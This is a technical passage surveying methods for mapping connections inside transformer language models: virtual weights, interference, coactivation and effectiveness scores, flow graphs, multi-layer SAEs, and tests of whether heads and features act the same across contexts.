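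$$V_{st} = \left( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell} \right) \cdot W_{enc,t}$$

If the source writes (1, 0) at one layer and (1, 1) at the next, its writes sum to (2, 1). If the target reads along (0.5, 1), the virtual weight is (2, 1) · (0.5, 1) = 2, so a source activation of 3 contributes 6 to the target on every prompt where it occurs.

Connections through attention heads also have a fixed part, which the head's attention scales. A complete map therefore needs a separate set of weights for every head, and additional sets for routes that pass through several heads.

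Virtual weights can show what a feature responds to before anyone runs the model on text. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the direction a feature reads by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives each token's direct contribution to that feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Polish and other European surnames.

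They also applied this to prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. They followed the fixed connections from first-layer features, through one attention head in layer 9, to features in the MLP block of layer 10. The strongest connections led back to two-digit numbers, although these make up only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The layer-10 features promoted years later than the numbers they responded to most, and suppressed earlier ones. But the researchers had chosen these features because their activations varied most over 100 such prompts, so the analysis depended on prompts as well as weights.

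### Interference weights

Looking up the largest virtual weights without that guidance often gives confusing results. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost every pair of features has some virtual weight between them. Virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called *interference weights*.

Unwanted weights arise, for example, when a model has to pass three features through two dimensions and recover them unchanged. The best it can do is point them 120 degrees apart. Each feature then has a weight of 1 to its own output and −0.5 to each of the others, where the ideal is 0. The −0.5 weights do no harm when only one feature is active, because the outputs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative values into zeros. But when two features are active, each lowers the other's output from 1 to 0.5.

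Olah and colleagues studied larger versions of this model, including one with 100 features in 20 dimensions. When they trained two copies from different random starting points, the weights the task needed were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. Features in a real one-layer language model had shown a similar pattern. Useful weights and interference weights can overlap in size, as they did for a feature that responds to base64 text, so discarding small weights doesn't separate them.

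One definition of interference compares each weight with its value in an ideal model that has room for every feature. Another depends on whether removing the weight makes the model's predictions worse. Both require too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, since a dictionary of 10 million features contains roughly 50 trillion pairs. Olah and colleagues describe their results as very preliminary, but they suspect that interference is the fundamental bottleneck for reading circuits from weights.

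It isn't obvious that a map should leave out these interference weights, since they are real connections. One hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail. An unusual prompt, and presumably steering, can activate two features that almost never occur together. A weight that was irrelevant on ordinary text may then affect the output. Olah and colleagues think ignoring interference is probably safe when studying alignment, though they aren't fully convinced. A map that leaves it out is best treated as describing only ordinary contexts.

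### Weighting by coactivation

A cheap way to filter out interference is to check how often two features are active together. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of features with a virtual weight between them were never active together over millions of tokens, so those weights had no effect on that text. *Expected residual attribution* (ERA) multiplies the virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting only the tokens where the target is active:

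$$V_{st}^{ERA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\right] V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over all tokens in a large sample of text. Weak activations are often hard to interpret, so *target-weighted expected residual attribution* (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$V_{st}^{TWERA} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\, a_s\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_t\right]}\, V_{st}$$

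The fraction is a coactivation factor, and it can completely reverse the ranking of two weights.

| | Virtual weight | Coactivation factor | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features never active together | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Features often active together | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |

A factor of 3 could come from a target that is active on only two tokens, at strengths 1 and 3, with the source at strengths 0 and 4 on those same tokens. The factor is (1 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (1 + 3) = 3. Rarity matters much more for ERA. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the source's average in the ERA formula is 4/1,000, and the ERA is only 0.0008.

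Anthropic's researchers tried TWERA on a feature that makes an 18-layer model name a game. Many of the feature's largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these connections and kept sensible ones, such as the connection to a feature for ultimate frisbee. Researchers have also used TWERA to predict the effects of steering, as a later section describes.

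The method can make two features that often appear in the same texts seem strongly connected even if one hardly affects the other. In the table's example, a virtual weight of 0.2 may be barely distinguishable from noise, yet it ranks far above a weight of 4 because its two features occur together. In practice, many extremely small virtual weights have high TWERA scores.

Inhibition is a more serious problem. If a source has a weight of −5 and always silences the target, the two are never active together, and the TWERA is 0, the same as for a connection that does nothing. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's features for well-known people suppress its "can't answer" features, and the more reliably they do so, the weaker the connection looks by this measure.

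The scores also depend on the sample of text. A map computed from novels could rank connections quite differently from one computed from programming code, even though the virtual weights are the same. Both formulas cover only direct connections at a single token position, so they leave out all the information that attention moves between positions.

Restricting the map to a narrow set of prompts is another way to reduce interference. For two-digit addition, Anthropic's researchers kept only features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 possible sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Features for answers ending in 5, for instance, received input from features for "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". The resulting map covers all the sums in the set but no other prompts.

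### Every connection in a one-layer model

Neither approach shows directly whether a connection helps the model. Turner and colleagues tested this in a transformer small enough to measure, with one layer, four attention heads, a 256-dimensional residual stream, and 2.9 million parameters. They trained it on about 98 million tokens of English text and code, and left out normalisation so that every path would be a fixed product of matrices. They replaced the MLP block with a transcoder of 4,096 features and added a correction term to make up for its errors.

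They then wrote out every virtual weight. The model has 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 positions, which makes 5,120 possible inputs. The connections fall into six families, and the counts below follow from the model's dimensions.

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs directly to output logits | 21 million |
| Inputs directly to features | 21 million |
| Features to output logits | 17 million |
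| Inputs through attention to output logits | 84 million |
| Inputs through attention to features | 84 million |
| Pairs of inputs, to attention scores | 105 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than a hundred times the number of parameters. The entries in this list interfere with each other because they all come from the same small set of matrices and so can't vary independently.

One of the texts contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", whose last two tokens are "IN" and "E". The model correctly predicts "E" after "IN", but the largest direct weight from "IN" promotes "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection runs from a token to a logit without passing through any learned feature, so a badly trained transcoder can't explain the large weight.

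### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored weights in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, whether for better or worse. They estimate it as

$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right]$$

where $a$ lists the weight's contributions to all the logits and $\mathrm{Var}_p$ is their variance under the model's output probabilities $p$. This approximates the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, between the outputs with and without the weight. For a weight $w$ that affects only the logit of token $j$, it simplifies to

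$$\mathrm{fisher}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\right]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source. The term $p_j(1-p_j)$ is close to zero when the token is almost impossible or almost certain. Take $s = 1$. A weight of 3 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00045, while a weight of 0.5 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.02. The second weight is six times smaller but about 44 times more effective. This is how the model can tolerate the "utions" weight, since other paths push that token's probability down so far that the weight hardly matters.

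*Helpfulness* is the average rise in the model's loss when researchers remove the weight. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so a positive score means that the weight improves predictions. For a weight to logit $j$, it is

$$\mathrm{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 - p_j\left(1 - e^{-sw}\right)\right) + s w\, \mathbb{1}(j = t)\right]$$

where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. The second term applies only when $j$ is that token. The "utions" weight is positive and "utions" never comes next, so only the first term applies, and it is always negative. The weight can only make the model's predictions worse.

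Most weights have mixed effects. Suppose a weight of 1 promotes a token with a probability of 0.01, again with $s = 1$. The weight is slightly harmful when a different token comes next, with a score of about −0.006, but scores about +0.99 when the promoted token does. If that happens once in a hundred times, the average is about +0.004, so the weight is helpful overall even though it is harmful 99 per cent of the time. Turner and colleagues found this kind of mixture throughout the model, which is why they needed up to a billion tokens to determine whether a single weight was helpful or harmful on average. So even a connection whose strength never changes can be helpful on one prompt and harmful on another.

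### What the scores reveal

Ranking the weights from "IN" by effectiveness gave much more sensible results than ranking them by size. The "utions" weight fell to about three orders of magnitude below the top weight, and "E" rose to second place behind "T". All the most effective weights led to upper-case continuations, which fits a token that tends to appear in all-caps text.

The size of a weight isn't always misleading, though. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text already pointed to the tokens used to write Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights suppressed tokens such as " European". However, the largest weights from a feature for the ends of French and other European words pointed to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved these down but left some harmful weights among the helpful ones.

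One feature shows why inhibition matters. It fires on line breaks in repetitive blocks of code, but its direct weight from the line-break token was small. Its largest positive direct weights came from positions in the text. These position weights were misleading because the same positions supplied a nearly equal and opposite input through attention. The strongest negative weights came from other whitespace tokens.

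Line breaks and other whitespace tokens both attend to signs of code, such as "public", and receive similar amounts of input from them. These negative direct weights stop the feature from firing on the other whitespace. For example, if attention supplied 5 units and the firing threshold were 4, the feature would fire with a direct input of 0.1 but not with one of −3.

TWERA would tend to miss such a connection, because the source is active when the target is off. Turner and colleagues avoid this for weights that lead to features by calculating whether the feature would have switched on without the weight:

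$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(f_{pre} - s w\right)$$

Here $f$ is the feature's activation and $f_{pre}$ is its input before the threshold. They found effectiveness quite similar to the earlier coactivation scores in most other respects, and they don't think refining it further is a priority.

Across a sample of 1,111 weights from all six families, the least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This makes sense because training does little to correct a harmful weight that barely affects the output.

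### Pruning still leaves a dense map

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them would leave a small, readable map. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token.

| Virtual weights removed | Rise in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

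A rise of 0.07 means the model's typical probability for the correct token falls by about 7 per cent, so most of the weights are dispensable. Choosing which weights to remove by effectiveness worked far better than removing the smallest ones. But keeping 15 per cent of the map's 331 million connections still leaves about 50 million, for a model with 2.9 million parameters. Pruning the map to roughly the size of the original model made performance much worse.

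A better score probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent had positive average helpfulness. Many of these averages were too small to distinguish from zero, but the clear cases alone still implied tens of millions of helpful weights in the whole model.

Most of those weights help very little. Keeping 2.43 per cent of them, or about 8 million weights, would preserve an estimated 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and keeping 13.6 per cent would preserve 99 per cent. Those 8 million weights are less than three times the size of the original model. However, the estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could do more damage. Finding the right 2.43 per cent would also require calculating the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of compute even in this model.

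Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem is the choice of units. A connection shared by every French word takes thousands of weights if the map lists each word separately, but perhaps only one if the map has a unit for French, so the same computation can look dense or sparse depending on the units. Some features in their transcoder also responded to several unrelated things, and the four attention heads probably mix functions too.

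The model is also a limited test case because its loss was still falling when training stopped, and a more thoroughly trained model might contain less interference. In the toy models, though, interference became more structured with further training and did not disappear.

### Matching features across layers

Other researchers have built maps by asking which features in different layers represent the same thing. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) compared SAE features by the directions they write. For a feature with direction $f$ in one place, the match elsewhere is the feature $j$ with the most similar direction:

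$$j = \arg\max_k \left( f \cdot W_{dec,k} \right)$$

All directions have length one, so the product is their cosine similarity. Computing it requires only the SAEs' weights. The researchers compared each feature in the residual stream after a layer with features in the stream before that layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. If the best match is in the earlier stream and the other two matches are poor, the feature was probably just passed along. If only the MLP match is good, the MLP block probably created it. The researchers then chained the matches from layer to layer into what they call a *flow graph*.

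In Gemma 2 2B, one flow graph began with features for experiments and abstract particle physics and ended with features for the Standard Model. Another helped explain why, in earlier work, strongly steering a feature for London made the model write about fashion and design. The London feature's matches in the early layers were related to fashion.

Similarity between two features is weaker evidence that one affects the other than a virtual weight is. Similarity compares what the two features *write*, whereas a virtual weight compares what the source writes with what the target reads. Two features can write similar things because both respond to the same third feature. To test for causation, Laptev and colleagues removed matched features at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the later feature switched off. It did so much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed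 one chosen at random from the five closest, so the matches do contain causal information. But most features switched off only after all their active matches were removed, and some stayed on even then.

The matches stay the same across contexts, but which ones are active varies. On one token, a feature might have an active match only in the attention output, while on another token it might have one in the earlier residual stream. On many tokens, none of a feature's matches were active, and this was the most common case in Gemma. Some of these cases may be matching errors, and the researchers also suspect that their attention SAEs were poorly trained. Because the map only shows where a feature might come from, they still have to check its actual source on a particular prompt.

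### The same feature at different layers

A *multi-layer SAE* uses one dictionary for the whole model, so there is no need to match features across layers. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained each one on the residual stream from every layer of a model, so that a feature has the same direction at every layer. Because what a layer adds to the stream stays there by default, they expected features to switch on at some layer and remain active.

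Over 10 million tokens, most features were indeed active at several layers. But on any one token, a feature was usually active at just one, and that layer changed from token to token. To measure this, Lawson and colleagues treated a feature's activations as a distribution over layers:

$$P(L = \ell \mid t, j) = \frac{h_j(x_{t,\ell})}{\sum_{\ell'} h_j(x_{t,\ell'})}$$

where $h_j(x_{t,\ell})$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ at layer $\ell$. Suppose a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, with equal strength. Its variance over layers is 0 for each token but 9 for the two together. In the Pythia models they tested, the variance for a single token was only about 1 to 10 per cent of the variance for the same feature across all tokens. The latter was itself 54 to 88 per cent of the variance over all features and tokens.

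The apparent conflict with the long flow graphs that Laptev and colleagues found may arise because the two methods treat gradual change differently. If the direction for a concept turns slightly at every layer, a flow graph can follow it through a series of close matches. A single dictionary has to use the same direction throughout, so it may represent the concept with one feature at layer 3 and another at layer 9. Lawson and colleagues tested this explanation by first aligning the layers with learned transformations. Features then stayed active over somewhat more layers on a single token, but the overall pattern remained. The SAE also kept only the 32 strongest features at each layer, so a feature that ranked 33rd would count as inactive even if it were still present.

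A shift in layer can look like a change of pathway on a map of connections. If information about a country reaches a certain feature at layer 5 on one prompt and layer 8 on another, a map with separate features for each layer would show two connections, even though the model may be doing much the same thing on both prompts. Merging features by meaning would remove that difference, but the map would no longer show which later layers can use the information.

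### Sparse connections between neurons

Neurons offer a way to draw the map without training a dictionary. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, asked how many earlier neurons and attention outputs are needed to determine whether a given neuron fires. They ranked each possible source $s$ for a target neuron $i$ by

$$R_{s \to i} = \langle w_i, u_s \rangle^2\, \mathrm{Var}(\hat{c}_s)$$

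where $u_s$ is the direction the source writes, $w_i$ is the direction the target reads, and $\hat{c}_s$ is the source's activation after normalisation. The squared term is a fixed virtual weight, and the variance comes from a sample of text.

Unlike TWERA, this score doesn't depend on whether the target is active, and it squares the weight, so inhibition counts as much as excitation. A source with a weight of −2 and a variance of 0.25 scores the same as one with a weight of 1 and a variance of 1. But the score doesn't measure whether a source matters in the contexts where the target fires.

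To test the ranking, Knittel and Pfister kept each neuron's highest-ranked inputs and replaced the others with their averages. In most layers, the top 5 per cent were enough to distinguish cases where the neuron fired from cases where it didn't, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A random 25 per cent scored only about 0.7 to 0.86 in each model's middle layer. The fixed weights alone gave nearly as good a ranking in three of the five models, all versions of GPT-2. In the other two, adding information about activations improved the ranking noticeably.

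These connections also held up when the researchers restricted every layer at once, so that errors could accumulate. The models' predictions barely changed as long as each neuron kept most of its inputs. As the researchers removed more inputs, the advantage over ordinary pruning began to shrink at 5 to 10 per cent of inputs in the two smallest GPT-2 models, about 15 per cent in the two larger ones, and 15 to 25 per cent in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

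Five per cent is sparse compared with the full model, but still hard to read as a circuit. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has more than 40,000 possible inputs, so 5 per cent is about 2,100. Far fewer matter on any one token, since most neurons are inactive. If a neuron depends on 10 per cent of its possible inputs and 5 per cent of those are active, only 0.5 per cent of the possible inputs influence it on that token, and which ones they are depends on the context.

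The results show that the selected inputs are sufficient, but not that they are necessary or that the set is as small as possible. They also come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Because the method takes attention outputs as given, a change in where a head attends can alter an input without appearing in the map.

### Splitting up the weights themselves

All these maps describe connections between units of activity. For *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, researchers at Goodfire instead divided the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into simple pieces:

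$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece reads from a single direction, $V_c$, and writes to a single direction, $U_c$. Training favours pieces that together reproduce the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one token. The output must also stay the same when any combination of the unneeded pieces is removed, including the most damaging combination an optimiser can find.

The researchers ended up with about 10,000 pieces in use, of which an average of 205 mattered at each position. Because the pieces come from the model's own weights, they are less likely than a transcoder to reproduce the model's outputs by a different mechanism. Enlarging a dictionary often splits one broad feature into several narrow ones, which would make one connection shared by many contexts look like many separate connections. The pieces avoid this problem. When the researchers allowed up to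 four times as many, the number in use hardly changed.

The decomposition is far from complete. Keeping only the pieces with any estimated importance at each position raised the loss from the original model's 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The decomposition could roughly withstand an optimiser that had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, but the outputs changed drastically when the optimiser had 160.

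The pieces also give a fixed map of attention. For a query piece $c$ and a key piece $c'$, the strength of their interaction in a given head is proportional to

$$U_{Q,c}^\top\, R_\tau\, U_{K,c'}$$

where $R_\tau$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. Many current models encode position in this way. Even this fixed interaction therefore has a different strength at different distances, and a single number per pair wouldn't describe it.

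One query piece responds to verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". It is active on most of them, but it usually matters to the output only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "it is" or "there are". It matters much less often after "she" or "they". This is because it interacts strongly with two key pieces, one for "it" and another mainly for "there", and has little effect on attention unless one of them is active earlier in the text. Judging by its activation alone, the query piece would seem to do the same job in "she is" as in "it is".

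The connection isn't perfectly selective either, since a verb late in a passage sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence. Turner and colleagues expect virtual weights between pieces like these to have interference similar to that in virtual weights between features, so a better decomposition would still need a way to separate useful connections from accidental ones.

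## Testing whether a feature or head has the same effect in every context

A head or feature can be active in two contexts but have a different effect in each. The direct test is to make the same change to it in several contexts and compare the effects. Neither a count of how often it recurs across prompts nor a fixed map of connections can reveal this difference.

### Same facts, different question

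In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) ran this kind of test with small graphs. Every prompt stated whether the connections A→B, B→C and A→C existed. One instruction asked whether the path from A to C through B was complete, and the other asked whether the direct connection A→C existed. If A→B and B→C exist but A→C doesn't, the right answers are "true" and "false" respectively. The prompts in each pair differed only in their instruction, so any difference inside the model came from the task rather than the facts.

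In each of five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, they picked three attention heads at increasing depth (H1, H2 and H3) and one point in the residual stream at a later layer. They then took two measurements. *Influence* is how far a later site $j$ moves when they push an earlier head $i$:

$$I_{ij}(x) = \frac{z_j^{+} - z_j^{-}}{2\delta}$$

Here $z_j^{+}$ and $z_j^{-}$ are the later site's positions after an upward and a downward push of size $\delta = 2$. The unit is one standard deviation along a fixed direction that separates the two instructions. If the later site is at 0.3 after the upward push and 0.1 after the downward one, the influence is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05.

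*Importance* is how much the answer suffers without the site:

$$P_i(x) = m(x) - m_i^{replace}(x)$$

where $m$ is the correct answer's logit minus the other answer's, and $m_i^{replace}$ is the same margin after they replace the site's activation with its average.

In the smallest model, Falcon-H1-1.5B, the same push on H1 had quite different consequences under the two instructions.

| Influence of H1 on | Path question | Direct-connection question |
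|---|---|---|
| H2 | −0.0145 | 0.0010 |
| H3 | 0.0107 | 0.0238 |
| Later residual stream | 0.0446 | 0.0346 |

Between the two tasks, one of H1's influences on later sites changed sign and almost vanished, one more than doubled and one fell by a fifth. No single scaling factor fits all three changes, so H1 didn't just matter more for one task than for the other. But pushing H1 by one standard deviation moved the later sites by less than 5 per cent of a standard deviation, so the effects are small.

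Mohapatra and Bassett also report that the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance in the four larger models. This result is weaker than it looks because the residual-stream site accounts for at least 97.8 per cent of the squared length of the importance pattern, so changes in the heads' importance can hardly alter the pattern's direction. In Gemma-2-9B, that site's importance fell from 8.0 to 3.3 logits between the two tasks, yet the pattern turned by only 4 degrees. When the researchers compared the three heads alone, influence changed more in two models and importance changed more in the other two, with no statistically clear difference in any model.

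### Switching the task from inside

Changing the instruction also changes the input text. To rule out the text as the cause, the researchers kept it fixed and changed the model's internal state. They used two simpler instructions, one asking whether fact 1 was true and the other asking whether fact 2 was true. On reference prompts where both instructions had the same answer, they computed the average difference between the residual streams under the two instructions, just before layer 12. Because the answers matched, this average shouldn't contain the answer. They then added it to the residual stream on new prompts that asked about fact 1, and subtracted it on prompts that asked about fact 2.

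On all 512 prompts where the two instructions required opposite answers, the edit made both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B give the answer for the instruction they hadn't received. On all 512 prompts where the answers agreed, both models still answered correctly. Random edits of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers. The edit covers every token from the fact number in the question to the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show exactly where the model stores the task.

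After the edit, the same heads responded to different facts. In Gemma, flipping fact 1 changed H3's output by a mean squared distance of 16.4 before the edit and 0.14 after it. Flipping fact 2 changed it by 0.21 before and 16.7 after. The selected heads' influence on later sites also moved closer to the pattern normally seen under the other instruction, with the squared distance falling by 93.2 per cent in Gemma and 76.7 per cent in Qwen.

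These results don't show that H2 or H3 causes the switch. The edit moved Gemma's average margin from 9.0 logits in favour of the written instruction's answer to 9.0 against it. Restoring H3 to its unedited output recovered 0.29 of those 18 logits, or 1.6 per cent, and restoring H2 recovered 1.1 per cent. In Qwen, the figures were 1.4 and 0.6 per cent. The new task state probably reaches the answer through many heads. Restoring a single head can also understate its contribution if later parts of the model compensate, as they do in other circuits.

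### Predicting one head's response from another's

If context changes what a head's output does, a prediction that takes the context into account should beat one that doesn't. The researchers tested this with a *response map*, a matrix that converts a change in H2's output into a predicted change in H3's:

$$M = \frac{1}{2} \sum_{k=1}^{2} \frac{b_k\, a_k^\top}{\lVert a_k \rVert^2}$$

To build the map, they pushed H2 up and down along two directions, one for each fact. The difference between H2's two outputs is $a_k$, and the resulting difference at H3 is $b_k$. They made one map for the normal run and one for the run with the task edit. Then they replaced H2's output with its value from a prompt where one fact was different, a change they hadn't used to build the maps, and predicted H3's response. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions.

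| | Map for the current state | Average of the two maps | Predicting no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0075 | 0.0161 | 0.0408 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.1000 | 0.1052 | 0.1240 |

Using the map for the current state instead of the average of the two maps cut the error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma and 5.0 per cent in Qwen. The last column helps explain this gap. Compared with predicting no change, the matched map cuts the error by 82 per cent in Gemma but only 19 per cent in Qwen. In Qwen, the linear map therefore fails to predict most of H3's response even when it matches the context. The formula could account for part of this, because its factor of one half would halve the prediction for a change along either test direction if the two were perpendicular.

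Each map also comes from the prompt it is used to make predictions about, so anyone using this method would have to push H2 on a prompt before predicting what another change to H2 would do there. The results therefore show that the relation between the two heads depends on the task, but not that it can be predicted for a new prompt. The gain came mostly from the two facts that the instructions asked about, and the choice of map made almost no difference for the third.

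Another experiment isolates the effect of a head's output more cleanly. The researchers asked versions of the two models fine-tuned on graph tasks whether two connections were both present. The first was always absent, so the right answer was always "false". They added one fixed vector to H2's output, taken from the change that appears when the first connection is present. H3's mean squared response was larger when the second connection was present, and the first would therefore decide the answer, than when the second was absent. The ratio was 1.40 in Gemma and 1.53 in Qwen. The same vector therefore had different effects because of a fact elsewhere in the prompt. However, in Gemma the difference appeared for only one of the two connections tested. For the other, it was slightly reversed after subtracting the effect of adding random vectors.

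### Heads that help on one task and hurt on another

Context can also change whether a head helps or hurts performance. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Wang, 2026) studied three Pythia models that had to infer a rule, such as "label a pair of numbers A if their sum exceeds 7", from four labelled examples. Some of the heads that responded to the example labels supported the correct answer (*writers*), and others suppressed it (*cancellers*). Removing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in every setting.

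These roles were stable when the kind of rule changed but the format and labels stayed the same, and less stable on other tasks. Six heads in Pythia-410M that were cancellers for one family of rules also suppressed the right answer on prompts about capital cities. On prompts about antonyms, however, they supported it, and removing them lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56. One of the six, head (11,4), also supported correct antonyms individually, but removing it alone lowered the logit by only 0.07, so most of the group's effect must come from the other heads or from how the six combine.

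The model is only 54.6 per cent accurate on the original task, where guessing would give about 50, so "suppressing the right answer" may partly reflect its failure to infer the rule. The antonym test also changes both the task and the answer format. It is good evidence that a head's role can reverse, but it doesn't show why.

Wang's results also show that strong effects can cancel out. In the same model, removing the writers lowered the score for the correct label by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Someone who ablated only the whole set would have concluded that it did nothing. Averaging across contexts can hide effects in the same way, if a feature raises an answer's score on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half.

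### Measuring the direction of a feature's effects

Averages are therefore a poor test of consistency, and it is better to look at the effects one context at a time. Hoang and colleagues do this for SAE features with *Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis* (FEGA), the method they used to get their counts for Gemma-2-2B.

For each feature, FEGA takes up to 64 contexts where the feature is active. In each context, it runs the rest of the model twice, once with the SAE's reconstruction of the residual stream and once with the same reconstruction minus the feature. Using the reconstruction in both runs matters because a comparison with the original activation would mix the feature's effect with the SAE's errors. If $\bar{h}$ is the full reconstruction, $\hat{h}_j$ the one without feature $j$, and $\phi$ the rest of the model up to the logits, the effect in context $c$ is

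$$\Delta_j^{(c)} = \phi^{(c)}\left(\hat{h}_j^{(c)}\right) - \phi^{(c)}\left(\bar{h}^{(c)}\right)$$

This is a list of changes, one for each token in the vocabulary. FEGA divides each list by its length, which keeps the direction of the effect and discards its size:

$$v_c = \frac{\Delta_j^{(c)}}{\lVert \Delta_j^{(c)} \rVert}$$

It then compares every pair of directions and averages the similarities. With $n$ contexts, the concentration score is

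$$C_{ray} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

If three effects all point the same way, each of the three pairs has a similarity of 1, so the score is 1. If one effect points the opposite way, one pair has a similarity of 1 and the other two have −1, so the score is (1 − 1 − 1) / 3 = −1/3.

A feature needs a score of at least 0.8 to count as having a single direction, which Hoang and colleagues call a *directed ray*. This threshold is strict enough that a few reversals can decide the result. A feature that has the same effect in all but three of 64 contexts, and exactly the opposite effect in those three, scores 0.82 and passes, but with four reversals it scores 0.76 and fails. A feature can also fail when its effects are fairly similar across contexts. At a score of 0.5, the individual effects still have an average cosine similarity of about 0.71 with their mean direction.

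If the score is low, FEGA tests for other patterns in a fixed order. The effects may point in opposite directions along one line, or fall into a few groups, each with its own direction. Two to eight dimensions may account for at least 90 per cent of their variation, or the effects may share an average direction and vary around it in only a few dimensions. If none of these patterns fits, FEGA tests for weaker signs of a pattern and labels effects "diffuse" if they clearly spread over many dimensions. It labels the remaining features "undefined".

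### Features for facts and features for operations

Hoang and colleagues expected the consistency of a feature's effect across contexts to depend on the feature's function, which they describe using two terms from programming. A *value-like* feature represents stable information, such as which country a city is in. A *pointer-like* feature helps carry out an operation on whatever is in the prompt, such as copying the word that followed an earlier phrase.

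They found the pointer-like features with four tasks: copying, matching trigger words to labels, applying made-up rules such as "every storpist is a stopin", and translating words after a few examples. In the translation task, the examples set the format, but the model has to know the translations already. A feature qualified for a task if it was active on at least 90 per cent of the task's examples and if, in at least 90 per cent of the groups of similar prompts, it was active on at least 90 per cent of the questions. Across the three types of SAE, 239 features qualified, counting a feature once for each task. The number of distinct features is lower because some qualified for more than one task. For example, four of the five copying features in one SAE also qualified for the trigger-word task.

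Of the 239, 159 had undefined geometry, 74 were diffuse, 3 had effects within a low-dimensional space, and 3 had a single direction.

For value-like features, the researchers searched for a set that could transfer a country from one prompt to another. Copying these features from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Paris should make the model output "Japan" without changing other attributes, such as the continent. The table shows how FEGA classified the features, leaving out a few rare patterns. The percentages are shares of the features with at least eight usable contexts.

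| | ReLU SAE | TopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features selected | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| With enough contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| Low-dimensional effects | 1,078 (14%) | 424 (36%) | 530 (30%) |
| Single direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 (24%) | 277 (24%) | 452 (26%) |
| Undefined | 4,760 (62%) | 441 (38%) | 759 (43%) |

Low-dimensional effects are much more common here than among the pointer-like features. The three SAEs have about the same share of diffuse features but differ in how many features have low-dimensional effects and how many fit no pattern.

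The search for country features was also not very selective. In the ReLU SAE it picked out 12,900 features, a fifth of the dictionary, and it seems unlikely that a model needs that many to represent countries. If many of them have little to do with countries, the 14 per cent figure could be too low for the features that do represent countries.

### Does the selection rule build in the scatter?

The pointer-like features had to be active on prompts with many different answers. Hoang and colleagues attribute the scatter to this variety, and the variety could produce scattered effects in FEGA even if a feature's function never changes.

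To see how strong this effect could be, suppose a feature always supports the correct answer, so that removing it lowers the correct token's logit and changes nothing else. The table shows what FEGA would measure in 64 contexts, divided evenly among different numbers of answers.

| Different answers | Concentration score | Variation within eight dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 100% |
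| 8 | 0.11 | 100% |
| 16 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 64 | 0.00 | 12.5% |

The feature does exactly the same thing in every row, but it would count as having a single direction in the first row, could count as low-dimensional in the next two, and would count as scattered in the last two. The copying prompts use randomly chosen words, so 64 prompts could easily have nearly 64 different answers.

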